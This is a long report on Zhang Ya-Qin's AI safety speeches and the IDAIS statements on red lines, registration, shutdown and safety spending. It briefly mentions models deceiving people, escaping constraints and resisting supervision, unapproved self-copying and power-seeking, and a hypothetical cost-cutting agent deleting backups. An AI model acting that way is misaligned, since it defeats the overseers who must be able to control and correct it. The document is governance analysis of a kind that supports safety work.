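# Zhang Ya-Qin's speeches on AI safety at Chinese forums

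## Zhang Ya-Qin, the three forums and his first safety appearances, to 2023

Zhang Ya-Qin (张亚勤) is a computer scientist who was president of the Chinese internet company Baidu from 2014 to 2019 and then founded the Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR) at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Since 2023 he has signed warnings that advanced AI could endanger human survival. He has also argued for specific safeguards, most fully in a 2024 speech with five proposals. The Chinese forums where he has spoken include three large annual events: the World AI Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai, the conference of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), and the Zhongguancun Forum, also in Beijing.

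His career helps explain why people in the industry listen to him. He entered university at 12 and took a doctorate in electrical engineering in the United States, according to Committee of 100's *Ya-Qin Zhang*, a profile from a non-profit that promotes exchange between the United States and China. He then spent 16 years at Microsoft, where he ran its Asian research laboratory, chaired Microsoft China and founded a regional research and development group that now has more than 8,000 scientists and engineers. At Baidu his responsibilities included cloud computing, AI chips, self-driving cars and government relations. AIR opened in December 2020. Tsinghua AIR's *Ya-Qin Zhang*, his official biography, also lists seats on the boards of four public companies and the chairmanship of the Apollo alliance, which has more than 200 partners working on autonomous driving. This background makes him hard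 to dismiss as an outsider who dislikes technology. He also has a stake in the growth of AI businesses, so his warnings run somewhat against his interest, and the measures he leaves out deserve attention.

### The forums and their audiences

WAIC is the most official of the three forums. *推动人工智能共治共享,世界需要“中国方案”* (2024), a China Daily editorial on that year's conference, lists nine organisers: the foreign ministry, the National Development and Reform Commission, the education ministry, the science and technology ministry, the industry and information technology ministry, the Cyberspace Administration, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the China Association for Science and Technology, and the Shanghai government. Premier Li Qiang opened the 2024 meeting with three proposals. Two concerned growth and access: joint research, data flows across borders, cheap AI services for small firms and help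 for developing countries. The third, which covered safety, called for shared rules and standards to keep AI reliable and controllable.

President Xi Jinping gave the opening speech in July 2026. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026) summarises the speech in four parts. In the second, on risk, Xi asked for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, so that AI stays "always under human control". He also objected there to governments that stretch the idea of national security in AI, presumably meaning Washington.

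WAIC is the natural place to bring a regulatory proposal because the bodies that organise it employ the officials who would have to draft a registration rule or licensing scheme. It also hosts a trade fair. The 2023 edition featured more than 400 companies and over 30 large models (Yicai Global, 2023), and Elon Musk spoke by video.

BAAI is a non-profit research laboratory, and its conference draws the people who build AI models. China Policy's *Beijing Academy of AI annual conference* (2023) gives the event's nickname as the "AI Spring Festival Gala", after the New Year television show that much of China watches. More than 200 scholars and practitioners took part in June 2023, some of them online, including researchers from Meta, DeepMind and Anthropic. Officials also attend, and Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and technology who later led China's delegation to the Bletchley summit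 on AI safety, gave a keynote. In the highlights translated in CSIS's *Brain-Computer Intelligence and Human-Computer Collaboration are Important Directions for AI Development* (2023), Wu focused on ChatGPT as the start of an industrial revolution and mentioned challenges only in a closing appeal for international cooperation.

Most of the safety material in 2023 came from foreign guests. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, spoke by video link to open a forum on AI safety and alignment (making AI systems pursue what people intend). Synced's *Forefront Dialogues With AI Luminaries Sam Altman, Yann LeCun, and Geoffrey Hinton* (2023) reports that Altman asked for international standards that all countries would help to write, and for verifiable ways of building trust that powerful systems are safe. He also hoped that Chinese researchers would make "great contributions" to the work, a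 remark that Science and Technology Daily (2023) also reported. Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer, closed the conference by saying he knew of no case in which something much less intelligent controlled something more intelligent. Yann LeCun, then at Meta, disagreed about the danger. He said that machines were nowhere near human level and that people would be able to control future ones by setting their objectives.

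The MIT physicist Max Tegmark appealed to the audience as people who could choose what to study. He urged more researchers to take up mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what a network's individual neurons and weights are doing. The eventual aim is to build systems that someone could guarantee to be trustworthy.

The Zhongguancun Forum is broader than the other two forums, covering all of science and technology, with AI as one strand. *应对时代挑战 推进科技合作* (Zhu, He and Wang, 2021) describes it as a national-level platform for scientists, company heads, new entrepreneurs and officials. It reports that the science ministry, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the China Association for Science and Technology and the Beijing city government ran the 2021 edition. The programme included talks, exhibitions and a trading section. Xi sent a video address, according to China Daily's *习近平向2021中关村论坛视频致贺*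 (2021).

China also used the 2021 forum to release its ethics norms for "new-generation" AI. In an interview published by Schwarzman College at Tsinghua, its dean, Xue Lan, said the norms were released there because the forum is China's best-known one on innovation, so they would reach the widest audience. Xue said the norms would give companies a clear standard and government departments a usable guide. Xue also argued that if the small problems of a new technology are ignored, they pile up until the whole of society turns against it and development stops.

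By 2025 the forum had 17 AI events over five days, with more than 60 scientists, experts, officials and company heads, according to *Nation's expertise in AI tech spotlighted*, by the reporter Zhang Linwan (2025). Talent, applications and investment were the main topics. Haidian, a district of Beijing, presented the next phase of its "AI Innovation Block", with support for funding, space, data infrastructure, talent and finance. The only call for regulation in that report came from the computer scientist Joseph Sifakis, who spoke by video. This audience's power is largely over money, so a speaker who wanted part of the research budget to go to safety would have reason to make the case here.

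### From "responsible AI" to existential risk

Zhang was already talking about AI ethics in January 2021, when he set out what he calls the 3R principles at an online meeting of the World Economic Forum. The principles, which Tsinghua AIR's *负责任发展AI技术的前提是各界保持开放型对话* (2021) reproduces, are that AI should be responsive to the needs of industry and society, resilient (transparent, explainable and robust), and responsible, meaning that engineers put ethics above the technology. Zhang had chaired Baidu's committee on data privacy and security. The moderator asked what would do most to keep AI use responsible, such as international red lines or informal deals between companies. Zhang answered with open dialogue and better tools, such as methods for computing on encrypted data or for training a model without sharing the original data. He was worried about biased data, leaks and vulnerable models,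 and machines escaping human control didn't come up.

ChatGPT seems at first to have made him more optimistic. In a keynote on 21 April 2023, summarised in the newsletter of Tsinghua AIR (2023), he called large models the operating system of the AI age and said the industry had run five kilometres of a 42-kilometre marathon. At an electric vehicle industry meeting that spring, he also called for ways to overcome the obstacles that kept driverless cars from getting licence plates, charging fares or running without a safety operator on board.

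On 8 June, the day before the BAAI conference opened, Zhang hosted Tegmark and David Krueger, a machine learning researcher at Cambridge, for a public conversation at Tsinghua on the risks of AI. He began by asking how far away "Life 3.0" was, the stage in Tegmark's book of that name at which a technological form of life can redesign its own hardware. Tsinghua AIR's *Max Tegmark & Professor David Krueger Discuss the Impact and Risks* (2023) lists the dangers the three discussed. Nobody fully understands why AI systems work as well as they do, so nobody can predict them reliably. That may be tolerable in a chatbot but would be catastrophic in a system that controlled nuclear weapons or biotechnology. Development is also outrunning safety research, because the companies developing AI are trying to maximise profit.

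Tegmark wanted AI itself to help produce mathematical proofs that a system is safe, while Krueger wanted the arms race to slow down. Apart from his introduction, AIR's report credits only the 3R formula of 2021 to Zhang alone, and it attributes the list of dangers to the three professors jointly. The event is therefore good evidence of what he was willing to host and put before his students, but weaker evidence of what he himself feared. His signature on the "Statement on AI Risk" is better evidence of that. According to the same report, all three had recently signed the statement, a single sentence of May 2023 that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. AIR described it more mildly, as a reminder not to overlook potential risks while pursuing technological progress.

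Zhang was in the line-up at BAAI that week. He had close ties to the host, since AIR and BAAI had a joint research centre for health computing and the academy's chairman, Zhang Hongjiang, was a visiting professor at AIR. Searches found no transcript of an exchange between Zhang Ya-Qin and Tegmark at the conference, and no remarks by Zhang Ya-Qin at WAIC 2023 or at the Zhongguancun Forums of 2021 to 2023.

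His next well-documented appearance was on 27 June, on a panel called "Generative AI: Friend or Foe" at the Summer Davos meeting in Tianjin, another World Economic Forum event. He was mostly positive about the technology. He said ChatGPT was the first software to pass the Turing test and that it opened a path to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the breadth of human ability. He added that almost a hundred Chinese companies had entered generative AI in about six months. He described AIR's uses of the technology, including a biomedical model with 1.6 billion parameters and simulated accidents for training self-driving cars, which are needed because real crashes are too rare to learn from.

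Zhang discussed danger only at the very end. AIR was putting large models onto phones, robots and other devices, and he said this carried significant risks because joining digital systems to physical objects and living things would bring "a plethora of safety issues".

Tsinghua AIR's *AI时代要给创业者、科研人员、企业更多信心* (2023) has a headline about giving entrepreneurs, researchers and companies more confidence, and its Chinese summary omits the warning. The warning appears in the English transcript below the summary, so readers of the Chinese could easily have missed it. The summary also includes the marathon comparison and the line about confidence, which are missing from the transcript but match AIR's account of the April keynote almost word for word. Either the transcript is incomplete or someone at AIR reused earlier text.

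### The first International Dialogue on AI Safety

From 18 to 20 October 2023, four months later, Zhang, Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao and Stuart Russell convened the first International Dialogue on AI Safety (IDAIS). It brought more than 20 scientists and governance experts to Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. Bengio and Yao hold the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley. CHAI, the non-profit FAR AI and the Ditchley Foundation were partners. The language was much stronger than it had been four months earlier. *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023), FAR AI's account, gives the purpose as preventing worst-case outcomes, including human extinction. The meeting took place just before the British government's summit at Bletchley and was partly intended to inform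 talks between governments.

Some of those present signed a joint statement, which CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) prints in full. The signatories feared that AI might soon help terrorists develop weapons of mass destruction and that future systems might escape human control altogether. Their demands were specific:

- Governments should require registration of any model above a certain capability threshold, open-source copies included. They should also monitor large data centres and keep track of AI incidents.
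- Developers of frontier models, the most capable of their time, should submit to independent audits and give the authorities their risk assessments, along with predictions of how their systems will behave.
- There should be red lines that trigger the immediate shutdown of a system and every copy of it. For the most advanced models, developers would have to satisfy regulators, during training and again before release, that the system won't cross them.
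- Leading developers should commit at least one third of their AI research and development spending to safety, and government agencies should fund academic and non-profit work on safety and governance in at least the same proportion.

Under the last point, a company with a $3 billion AI research budget would have to spend $1 billion on safety. But the statement doesn't define safety research, so a firm could meet part of this by relabelling reliability work it would have done anyway. It also gives no capability threshold for registration.

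Tsinghua AIR (2023) published the statement in English and Chinese, and the Chinese version is firmer in places. The English text reads that AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades", but the Chinese uses 将 ("will") instead of "may". The Chinese version also requires developers to make their case on red lines to get the regulator's approval, which comes close to a licensing system. Tegmark signed the statement, as did four prominent Chinese scientists: Zhang, Yao, Zhang Hongjiang of BAAI, and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

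Zhang told the press that it was crucial for governments and companies to "invest heavily in frontier AI safety research and engineering", but gave no figure. Bengio wanted developers to demonstrate that their approach was safe before they trained or deployed anything, and Russell added that those who couldn't should not be allowed to build. The text Zhang signed includes the demand for spending and, for the most advanced models, a version of what Bengio and Russell wanted.

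## The 2024 speeches: three risks and five proposals

The October 2023 statement demanded red lines without saying what they were. The second dialogue, held in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024, named five. It was a closed-door meeting at a hotel by the Summer Palace, with more than 30 experts, among them Hinton, Yao, Russell, Xue Lan and the former diplomat Fu Ying. BAAI initiated it, and Zhang Hongjiang and Bengio were the co-chairs, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Hinton, Bengio, Zhang Ya-Qin, and Others Sign Consensus* (2024). The red lines in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) are these:

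- No AI system should be able to copy or improve itself unless humans explicitly approve and help. Building a new system of similar or greater ability counts as well.
- No system should act to increase its own power and influence unduly.
- No system should give substantial help to people designing weapons of mass destruction.
- No system should be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial loss or comparable harm.
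- No system should be able to keep misleading its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross the other four lines.

Enforcing the other lines depends on the last one, since a regulator learns little from a test for self-copying if the system can fake the result. For enforcement, the signatories repeated three demands from October: that powerful models be registered, that developers provide evidence (now including mathematical proofs) that their systems won't cross the lines, and that a third of AI research and development budgets go to safety. They added that a country should get access to global markets only if an international audit found that its rules met the standard.

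Zhang signed, and so did people with AI products to sell, including Zhang Peng, chief executive of the model developer Zhipu AI, and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance, according to the list kept by IDAIS. On the second day the scientists took the proposal to senior Chinese officials and company heads. The organisers' release, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), reports that the officials "expressed enthusiasm" but names none of them and mentions no commitment.

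### Three risks, in two versions

Two weeks later, on 24 March, Zhang spoke at the China Development Forum, a Beijing conference run by the State Council's research centre. According to the organisers' summary (China Development Research Foundation, 2024), he expected three risks as AI came into mass use over the next five years. The first was false information. The second was hallucination, where models confidently produce falsehoods, which would do harm on a much larger scale once the same models ran machines or worked inside living bodies. The third came from connecting models to the economy, the financial system, the military and the power grid.

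He made five suggestions there: labels on AI-generated characters, a "mapping and registration" mechanism to tie each robot to a person or company, tiered supervision, more money for risk research, and red lines, for which he pointed to the Beijing statement. The summary gives no percentage for the research money and doesn't mention human extinction.

Extinction-level danger does appear in a set of undated notes by Zhang that Tsinghua AIR published on its website. He must have written them that spring, because they describe the March meeting as an event of "this year". Here too there are three risks, but the list is different:

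1. **False information.** Models can imitate voices, pictures and video so well that fakes of Joe Biden and Donald Trump might affect the fairness of the American election.
2. **Loss of control or misuse** once AI moves from information into physical and biological systems. Zhang expected this risk to grow exponentially as models spread through finance, the military and decision-making.
3. **Existential risk**, which he compared to nuclear weapons and pandemics.

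The difference may reflect caution in front of an official audience, or the conference summary, which gives each speaker a few paragraphs, may have left the point out.

Zhang also wrote in the notes that some technologists in his own field want to finish the models and algorithms first and let the government regulate afterwards. He called this wrong because it may be too late by then, and he wanted officials involved from the start. Xue Lan, who had signed the same Beijing statement, had a different emphasis at WAIC that July. The Shanghai newspaper Wen Hui Bao (2024) reported that he advised being patient with the technology, leaving more to the market and keeping premature rules from dampening the industry's expectations.

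These notes contain Zhang's strongest demands of the year. He asked for compulsory registration of powerful models and the immediate shutdown of any system that crosses a red line, following the October 2023 statement from IDAIS (2023) almost clause by clause. However, he proposed spending 10% on safety instead of the statement's one third.

### The five proposals of June 2024

In May, *Science* published *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024), which Zhang co-authored. Its abstract warns of "an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems". Zhang's fullest list of remedies followed on 6 June, in *人工智能发展的一些观点* ("Some views on the development of AI", 2024). According to a Tsinghua AIR newsletter, he gave a talk of that title at the Taihu Dialogue in Wuxi, where AIR was opening an innovation centre with the city government. It was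 therefore an industry event, not one of the three forums. Most of the text is about technical trends and driverless cars, and the proposals come near the end.

**Tiered governance.** Zhang wanted large models sorted into classes, with limits on where frontier models may operate and a system for evaluating them. He gave medicine and driving as examples of settings that need strict safety standards. The evaluation would cover accuracy, response speed, use of resources and privacy, among other things. This list is close to what a careful customer would check before buying, and it doesn't include tests of whether a model can help make a weapon or deceive its testers, which the Beijing statement would require.

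**Labelling and entity mapping.** Zhang proposed that AI-generated content and digital humans carry a label, as advertisements do. Each robot would count as a subordinate and would have to map to a principal, such as a person, a company or another legal entity, so that investigators can trace responsibility when something goes wrong.

If a home robot spills boiling soup on an elderly man, investigators can use its identity number to find its entry in a register. If the entry names the family, the inquiry starts with how they used the robot and whether somebody had disabled a sensor. If it names the manufacturer, the inquiry starts with the design. But the entry might name the family when the fault came from the manufacturer's software update. Investigators would still have someone to question, but liability law would have to settle who pays, because Zhang's text doesn't say which principal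 the entry should name or how to divide the blame.

**At least 10% for risk research.** Zhang proposed that companies, national funding bodies and research institutes put more than a tenth of their investment in large models into research on AI risk. He included both policy work, such as drafting rules and coordinating them between countries, and technical work, such as models whose reasoning people can explain and systems designed with risk in mind from the start. In the spring notes, he had said that paying engineers as well as policy scholars to do this work would let researchers, companies and government move forward together instead of as opponents.

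**Red lines.** The text repeats two of the five Beijing lines almost word for word, the ones on self-copying or self-improvement and on power-seeking, and follows them with an ellipsis. The ellipsis presumably stands for the other three, but a reader in Wuxi who hadn't seen the Beijing statement wouldn't learn that they dealt with weapons, cyberattacks and deception.

The first of these lines is also in tension with another part of the same text. The trends Zhang welcomed there include agents that plan tasks, write code and achieve a high degree of "self-iteration, upgrading and optimisation". The two passages are compatible only if a human approves and assists each improvement, and Zhang doesn't explain in the text what approval would involve, such as whether one signature at the start of a project would cover a thousand automatic revisions.

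On **international coordination**, Zhang asked for joint laboratories, common technical standards and a mechanism for coordinating on data privacy and security. These requests are milder than the Beijing statement's proposal to make access to world markets depend on an audit.

The June text also has a forecast, which helps explain the order of his worries. Writing in June 2024, Zhang expected artificial general intelligence in 15 to 20 years, so between 2039 and 2044. It would arrive in three stages, each ending when machines pass what he called a new Turing test:

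- Information intelligence, covering language, images, sound and video, within five years (by 2029).
- Physical intelligence, meaning robots and vehicles that understand and act in the real world, within ten years (by 2034).
- Biological intelligence, which joins models to brains, bodies and other living things, within 20 years (by 2044).

He defined the test precisely only for driverless cars, which he thought would be the first physical systems to pass it. They would have to be at least ten times safer than human drivers and drive as naturally as an experienced person. He expected cars to reach this standard in one large city in 2025, and a tenth of new cars to be able to drive themselves by 2030. In the spring notes he had been less precise about general intelligence, putting it ten or even 20 years away. Even so, he wrote that spring that technical work on risk "must start now".

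### The WAIC talk of 5 July

A month later, on 5 July 2024, Zhang presented the proposals in Shanghai at the Frontier AI Safety and Governance Forum, a WAIC event hosted by Concordia AI, an organisation working on AI safety in China. According to Concordia AI's summary (2024), he had four concerns: loss of control, misuse, the difficulties of embodied AI (AI in robots and other machines), and existential risks from artificial general intelligence. His five measures were tiered governance, ways of identifying AI-generated content, devoting 10% of AI research and development "efforts" to safety and security, clear red lines, and stronger international channels of communication.

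The concerns were largely the same as in the spring. Loss of control and misuse, which had shared an entry, were now listed separately. False information was no longer listed, although Zhang still proposed labelling, the remedy for it. Concordia AI's summary doesn't mention tracing robots to their owners or makers. Zhang may have left that out, or the summary may have merged it with the point about identifying content.

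Other speakers shared Zhang's concerns. In the same session, Bengio presented the interim international scientific report on advanced AI and stressed how far current technical methods fall short. Gao Wen, the director of Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, also proposed prevention in several tiers, and Dawn Song of Berkeley described how easily attackers get around existing safeguards. A deputy secretary-general of the Shanghai government opened the forum, and much of the rest of the day went to officials and foreign policy specialists, including Singapore's chief AI officer and the president of the Carnegie Endowment.

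Zhang shared this vocabulary with Yao. On 4 July, at another WAIC forum, Yao had sorted the risks of large models into information, physical and biological risks, plus existential threats. This account comes from *World Artificial Intelligence Conference 2024 • Forum on Frontier Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (2024), published by I-AIIG, Tsinghua's institute for AI governance, which doesn't list Zhang among the speakers. Both men work at Tsinghua and had signed the same statements, so it is hard to say who came up with the scheme first.

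Zhang's only other appearance at the three forums in these months was in June, when he joined Kai-Fu Lee on the main stage of the BAAI conference. Lee, the founder of the model developer 01.AI, had been among the company heads at the March meeting. Tsinghua AIR's newsletter for the first half of 2024 gives their topic as the road to artificial general intelligence, but no transcript has been found. The newsletter lists no talk by Zhang at the Zhongguancun Forum.

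### What fell away between spring and summer

| | IDAIS, October 2023 | IDAIS, March 2024 | Spring notes | June text | WAIC talk in July |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share for safety | One third of AI R&D | One third of AI R&D | 10% of investment | At least 10% of large-model investment | 10% of AI R&D "efforts" |
| Registration of powerful models | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Not reported |
| Shutdown after a crossed line | Yes | Not spelled out | Yes | No | Not reported |
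| Developers must prove safety | Yes | Yes | No | No | Not reported |
| Red lines named | None | Five | None | Two | Not reported |
| Labels on AI content | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Robots traced to a legal entity | No | No | Yes | Yes | Not reported |

The proposals that lasted are those a company could adopt without slowing down much. Labels and traceable robots, which Zhang added himself, would help the industry by making its products easier to trust. The June text omits the measures that would let a government find out who is building a dangerous model and stop it. Without those measures, nobody is responsible for detecting or responding to violations of the red lines.

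Zhang gave no reason for the change. The occasion is a more likely explanation than a change of mind about the danger. He had co-authored the *Science* paper only weeks before, and in September he signed the statement of a third dialogue, in Venice, which IDAIS summarises as a call for emergency preparedness agreements, safety guarantees for advanced systems and more research on checking developers' claims. A city government that had just helped open a centre to attract AI companies was an odd audience for a speech about compulsory shutdown. Authorship may also have played a part, since the demands for registration and shutdown came from a text that many people had negotiated, and Zhang repeated them in his own list of policies for only one season.

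### A tenth of what?

The ten per cent looks like a reduction from the one third that Zhang had signed for in October and again in March. The size of the reduction depends on which spending the percentage applies to, and that changed between June and July. Suppose a company spends 10 billion yuan on large models in a year, 7 billion on chips and data centres and 3 billion on research. Under the June wording, it would owe 1 billion yuan to risk research. Under the July wording, which counts only research and development, it would owe 300 million. The scientists' one third, applied to the same 3 billion, would be 1 billion, the same as under the June wording.

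For a company that spends heavily on hardware, the June proposal could be as demanding as the statements Zhang signed, but only if the company excludes hardware from its research budget. An AI laboratory could reasonably argue that most of its computing is research. The amount proposed in July is less than a third of the amount in the statements, regardless of how hardware is classified.

Others at the same forum asked for more. Ji Weidong, a law professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, supported devoting one third of AI research and development to safety and assurance. Wang Yingchun of Shanghai AI Lab explained the laboratory's "45-degree law", under which capability and safety should advance at a ratio of about 1:1, following the diagonal on a graph of one against the other. This rule concerns pace and doesn't directly imply a budget, because a unit of safety may cost more or less than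 a unit of capability. It also needs a common scale for measuring the two, which Concordia AI's account doesn't give. Zhang's tenth was the lowest figure of the day, but a finance department could calculate it.

Even a tenth may have been far more than was usually spent on safety. A Wen Hui Bao reporter heard at WAIC that 99% of the computing used for AI went into improving performance and less than 1% into safety. The reporter doesn't say who measured this or how, and computing isn't the same as money, so the figure is at best a rough indication of spending.

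It is just as unclear what would count towards the 10%. The June text refers to "risk research", which is fairly clear, but the July summary has "safety/security", probably because the Chinese word *anquan* covers both. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) urges caution about the growing Western belief that Chinese and foreign ideas of AI safety are converging. "Safety/security" leaves even more room for relabelling than the October statement did, since a company could count its ordinary cybersecurity spending or the wages of staff who filter a chatbot's answers. None of Zhang's 2024 texts proposes an auditor for the spending or a penalty for falling short.

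### Sorting risks in advance

Zhang Linghan, a law professor at China University of Political Science and Law and a member of the UN's advisory body on AI, touched on a different weakness of tiers when she pointed out limits of governing AI by risk at the same forum. She described China's approach as based on values instead, and as separating AI's immediate risks from its uncertain future effects. That distinction matters for Zhang Ya-Qin's scheme because uncertain effects are harder to rank. A regulator can rank a surgical robot above a translation app because everyone knows what surgery involves. Ranking a frontier model requires predicting what it will be able to do, and there are no past accidents to learn from for the dangers that worry Zhang Ya-Qin most.

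His texts differ on what the tiers should measure. In the spring notes he sorts models by capability. Ordinary models need little oversight, but it is mandatory for a model like Sora, OpenAI's video generator. At the China Development Forum he sorted by domain, with separate levels for physical and biological uses. In the June text he starts with frontier models and then turns to the setting in which they operate. These criteria can conflict. A very capable general chatbot would be in the top tier by capability but near the bottom by setting, even though someone might ask it for help with a pathogen.

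Zhang Linghan's objection is weaker against entity mapping. She wanted Chinese rules to encourage development while keeping a reasonable framework of legal responsibility, and a register linking robots to people and companies would fit that aim well.

Red lines avoid the problem of ranking because they apply to every system, but they depend on tests that can detect when a system crosses one. In Shanghai, the panel after Zhang's session agreed that existing methods could not ensure that models are safe. One panelist, Yang Yaodong of Peking University, was particularly worried about self-copying and self-improvement, the first of Zhang's red lines. Wei Kai, of the government-affiliated China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, presented a benchmark intended partly to check red lines, but the experts who discussed testing that day considered current evaluations insufficient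 and ad hoc.

The World Economic Forum (2025) cited the Beijing statement when it argued for red lines on both harmful uses of AI by people and harmful behaviour by AI systems themselves. The two red lines that Zhang spelled out in June both concern the behaviour of systems. In August 2026 Xue Lan was still proposing red lines, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, in an interview reported by Yicai (2026). Yicai added that there was a long way to go from consensus to a working mechanism.

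## The speeches of 2025 and 2026: AI agents and the limits on them

In his June 2024 text, Zhang treated AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks by themselves, as one of five technical trends. By March 2025 they were his main safety concern. That month he spoke on a panel about balancing the use of AI with its governance at the Boao Forum for Asia, an annual political and business meeting on Hainan island that is separate from the three forums. He argued that agents can plan and learn for themselves, but that nobody can control the path they take, which creates unknown risks. He therefore wanted red lines for agents, such as a ban on self-copying, according to the news site Huanqiu (2025).

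Suppose a company tells an agent to cut its cloud-computing bill. The agent might switch off idle machines, as the company hoped, or it might delete the backups. The instruction sets the goal but not the method, so a manager who approves it hasn't approved everything the agent does to carry it out. A red line prohibits certain actions whatever the goal is. Self-copying is a sensible one to prohibit first, because shutting a system down achieves little if copies of it are running elsewhere.

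The ban as Huanqiu reports it is broader than the Beijing line of 2024, which allowed copying with human approval and help. A flat ban would stop an agent from starting fifty copies of itself to search fifty databases, which may be quite an ordinary thing to do.

On the same panel, Zeng Yi presented a finding that making a large model safer has no significant effect on its ability to solve problems. This weakens the usual objection that safety slows development. It is less clear that the finding answers that objection for agents, since a ban on copying removes something an agent could use to finish its work.

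### Sharper warnings, vaguer remedies

Zhang's most detailed warning of 2025 is an editorial in the Chinese journal *Science & Technology Review*, titled "Seize the great opportunity of AI" in translation. He wrote that the risk of people misusing AI to cause chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm had risen from "low" to "medium", though he didn't say whose scale this was. He also wrote that models were increasingly deceiving people, escaping constraints and resisting human supervision, especially when new versions came out. He warned that as agents spread, their behaviour would become hard to predict and could set off chain reactions, most dangerously in scientific research and critical infrastructure.

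He also wrote that the computing that agents need was growing tenfold a year and that the length of task AI can handle was doubling every seven months. At that rate, a system that can manage a one-hour task today would manage an eight-hour one in 21 months. He thought the world's ability to govern AI was getting weaker. He called for global cooperation and new governance mechanisms, but did not repeat the specific proposals of 2024.

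He sounded much calmer on 30 September 2025, in a public conversation at Tsinghua with Zhu Min, a former deputy governor of China's central bank. Tsinghua University PBC School of Finance's *Zhu Min in Dialogue with Zhang Yaqin* (2025) reports that he had "strong confidence in AI's controllability". He argued that humans define the algorithms and that earlier industrial revolutions did far more good than harm in the long run. His own remarks at Boao are a good reply to the first argument: humans write the training algorithm, but they don't choose each step an agent takes afterwards. The historical argument is also weaker for machines that deceive their supervisors, because the machines of earlier industrial revolutions didn't do this. The two positions are consistent if he meant that people will eventually learn to control AI, while particular agents remain risky now.

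It is hard to tell whether he still held to the five proposals. On 6 June 2025 he spoke again at the Taihu Dialogue in Wuxi, under almost the same title as the 2024 text, but Tsinghua AIR's notice doesn't report what he said. His keynote on 19 November 2025, at a meeting of young leaders in Beijing run by the think tank Center for China and Globalization, is better documented. In the published highlights (Zhang 2025, in *Embracing the New Wave of AI*), he says the risk "is real", especially as AI moves into physical and biological domains, and that it needs "specific and very prompt measures". The highlights don't include any such measures, though the organisers may have cut them.

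In the same speech he predicted an "internet of agents", in which every person and device has agents that work together and evolve. He also expected 80% of models to be open, meaning others can download and run them. Both developments would make entity mapping harder. The developer of an open model may not know who is running it, and when several agents share a job, the one that causes the damage may be acting on another's request.

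### The forecasts and the missing ten per cent

In the November speech Zhang predicted artificial general intelligence (AGI) in digital systems in "probably less than five years". In June 2024 he had given an estimate of 15 to 20 years. The figures differ mostly because the earlier one was for general intelligence as a whole, while the later one was for the first of his three stages. His dates for the stages hardly changed.

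| Stage | June 2024 | September 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | By 2029 | About 2029 | Before the end of 2030 |
| Physical | By 2034 | About 2035 | Driverless cars 2028–2030, humanoid robots about 2035 |
| Biological | By 2044 | 2040–2045 | 2040–2045 |

Zhang's forecast for self-driving cars slipped. In 2024 he expected them to pass his "new Turing test" in one large city in 2025. In November 2025 he said they were 17 times safer than human drivers, well above the tenfold margin he had set. He based this on 200 million kilometres of driving by Apollo Go, the robotaxi service that grew out of a programme he had started at Baidu. Yet he said the cars would need another three to five years to pass the test. He may have had more than one city in mind, or the cars may still not have driven naturally enough.

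In these remarks, he neither repeated nor withdrew the proposal to spend 10% on safety. The 10% in the *Science & Technology Review* editorial is the share of new cars that he expected to be highly automated by 2030.

### Three measures for agents

Zhang was more specific in spring 2026. At Boao on 25 March he called 2026 the first year of AI agents and said that every agent must correspond to a clearly responsible entity, according to *This year can be called the first year of AI intelligent entities* (GMT8 Press, 2026), a short item from a news aggregator. He also proposed labeling AI-generated content, making all agents traceable to accountable entities, and prohibiting "unrestricted self-replication", according to a longer article published by the World Internet Conference (2026). That article doesn't name the event, but it was probably Boao, since the text appears to continue *Asia turns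 a new leaf in its AI ascent* (Li, 2026), a China Daily report on that meeting.

All three measures come from the 2024 list, but the article omits tiered governance and the research money. Because it says "unrestricted", the rule would still let the agent with fifty databases do its job. But it doesn't specify who sets the restrictions, and a developer could claim to comply by setting a limit of a million copies.

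He also gave a practical reason for labelling. He said that about 65% of online content was now generated by AI, and that models trained on it would be trained on their own output. The article gives no source for the figure.

The larger change is that entity mapping now covers software. A robot has a body that can carry an identity number and usually stays with one owner, whereas an agent may exist for ten seconds and hand half its task to another company's agent. If an AI travel agent uses a second agent to book a hotel, and the second agent leaks the customer's passport details, a register would lead investigators to two companies. They would also need a log of the agents' requests to each other, which Zhang's reported remarks don't mention.

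### The three forums without Zhang

None of the accounts consulted for WAIC and the BAAI conference in 2025 and 2026, or for the Zhongguancun Forum in March 2025, names Zhang as a speaker. It is unclear whether he spoke at the Zhongguancun Forum in spring 2026. The accounts are selective, and WAIC alone had more than 100 smaller forums in 2025, so they may have missed a talk. But Tsinghua AIR's own report on the first half of 2025 lists his appearances at Davos, Boao, an electric vehicle forum and Wuxi, and no talk at Zhongguancun or BAAI. A scheduling clash would explain the lack of a BAAI talk, since Beijing Daily's *BAAI Conference 2025 Opens, Yin Yong Attends and Delivers Remarks* (2025) dates the opening to 6 June, the day Zhang was speaking in Wuxi.

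Agents became a main subject at these events anyway. BAAI held one forum on them in 2025 and three in June 2026, when more than 10,000 people attended in person, according to Huanqiu's *2026智源大会闭幕,全景展现AI从数字世界迈向物理世界* (2026). The academy's chairman, Huang Tiejun, expected machines to have superhuman physical abilities by about 2035, close to Zhang's date for humanoid robots. He warned that people might then be unable to control them physically.

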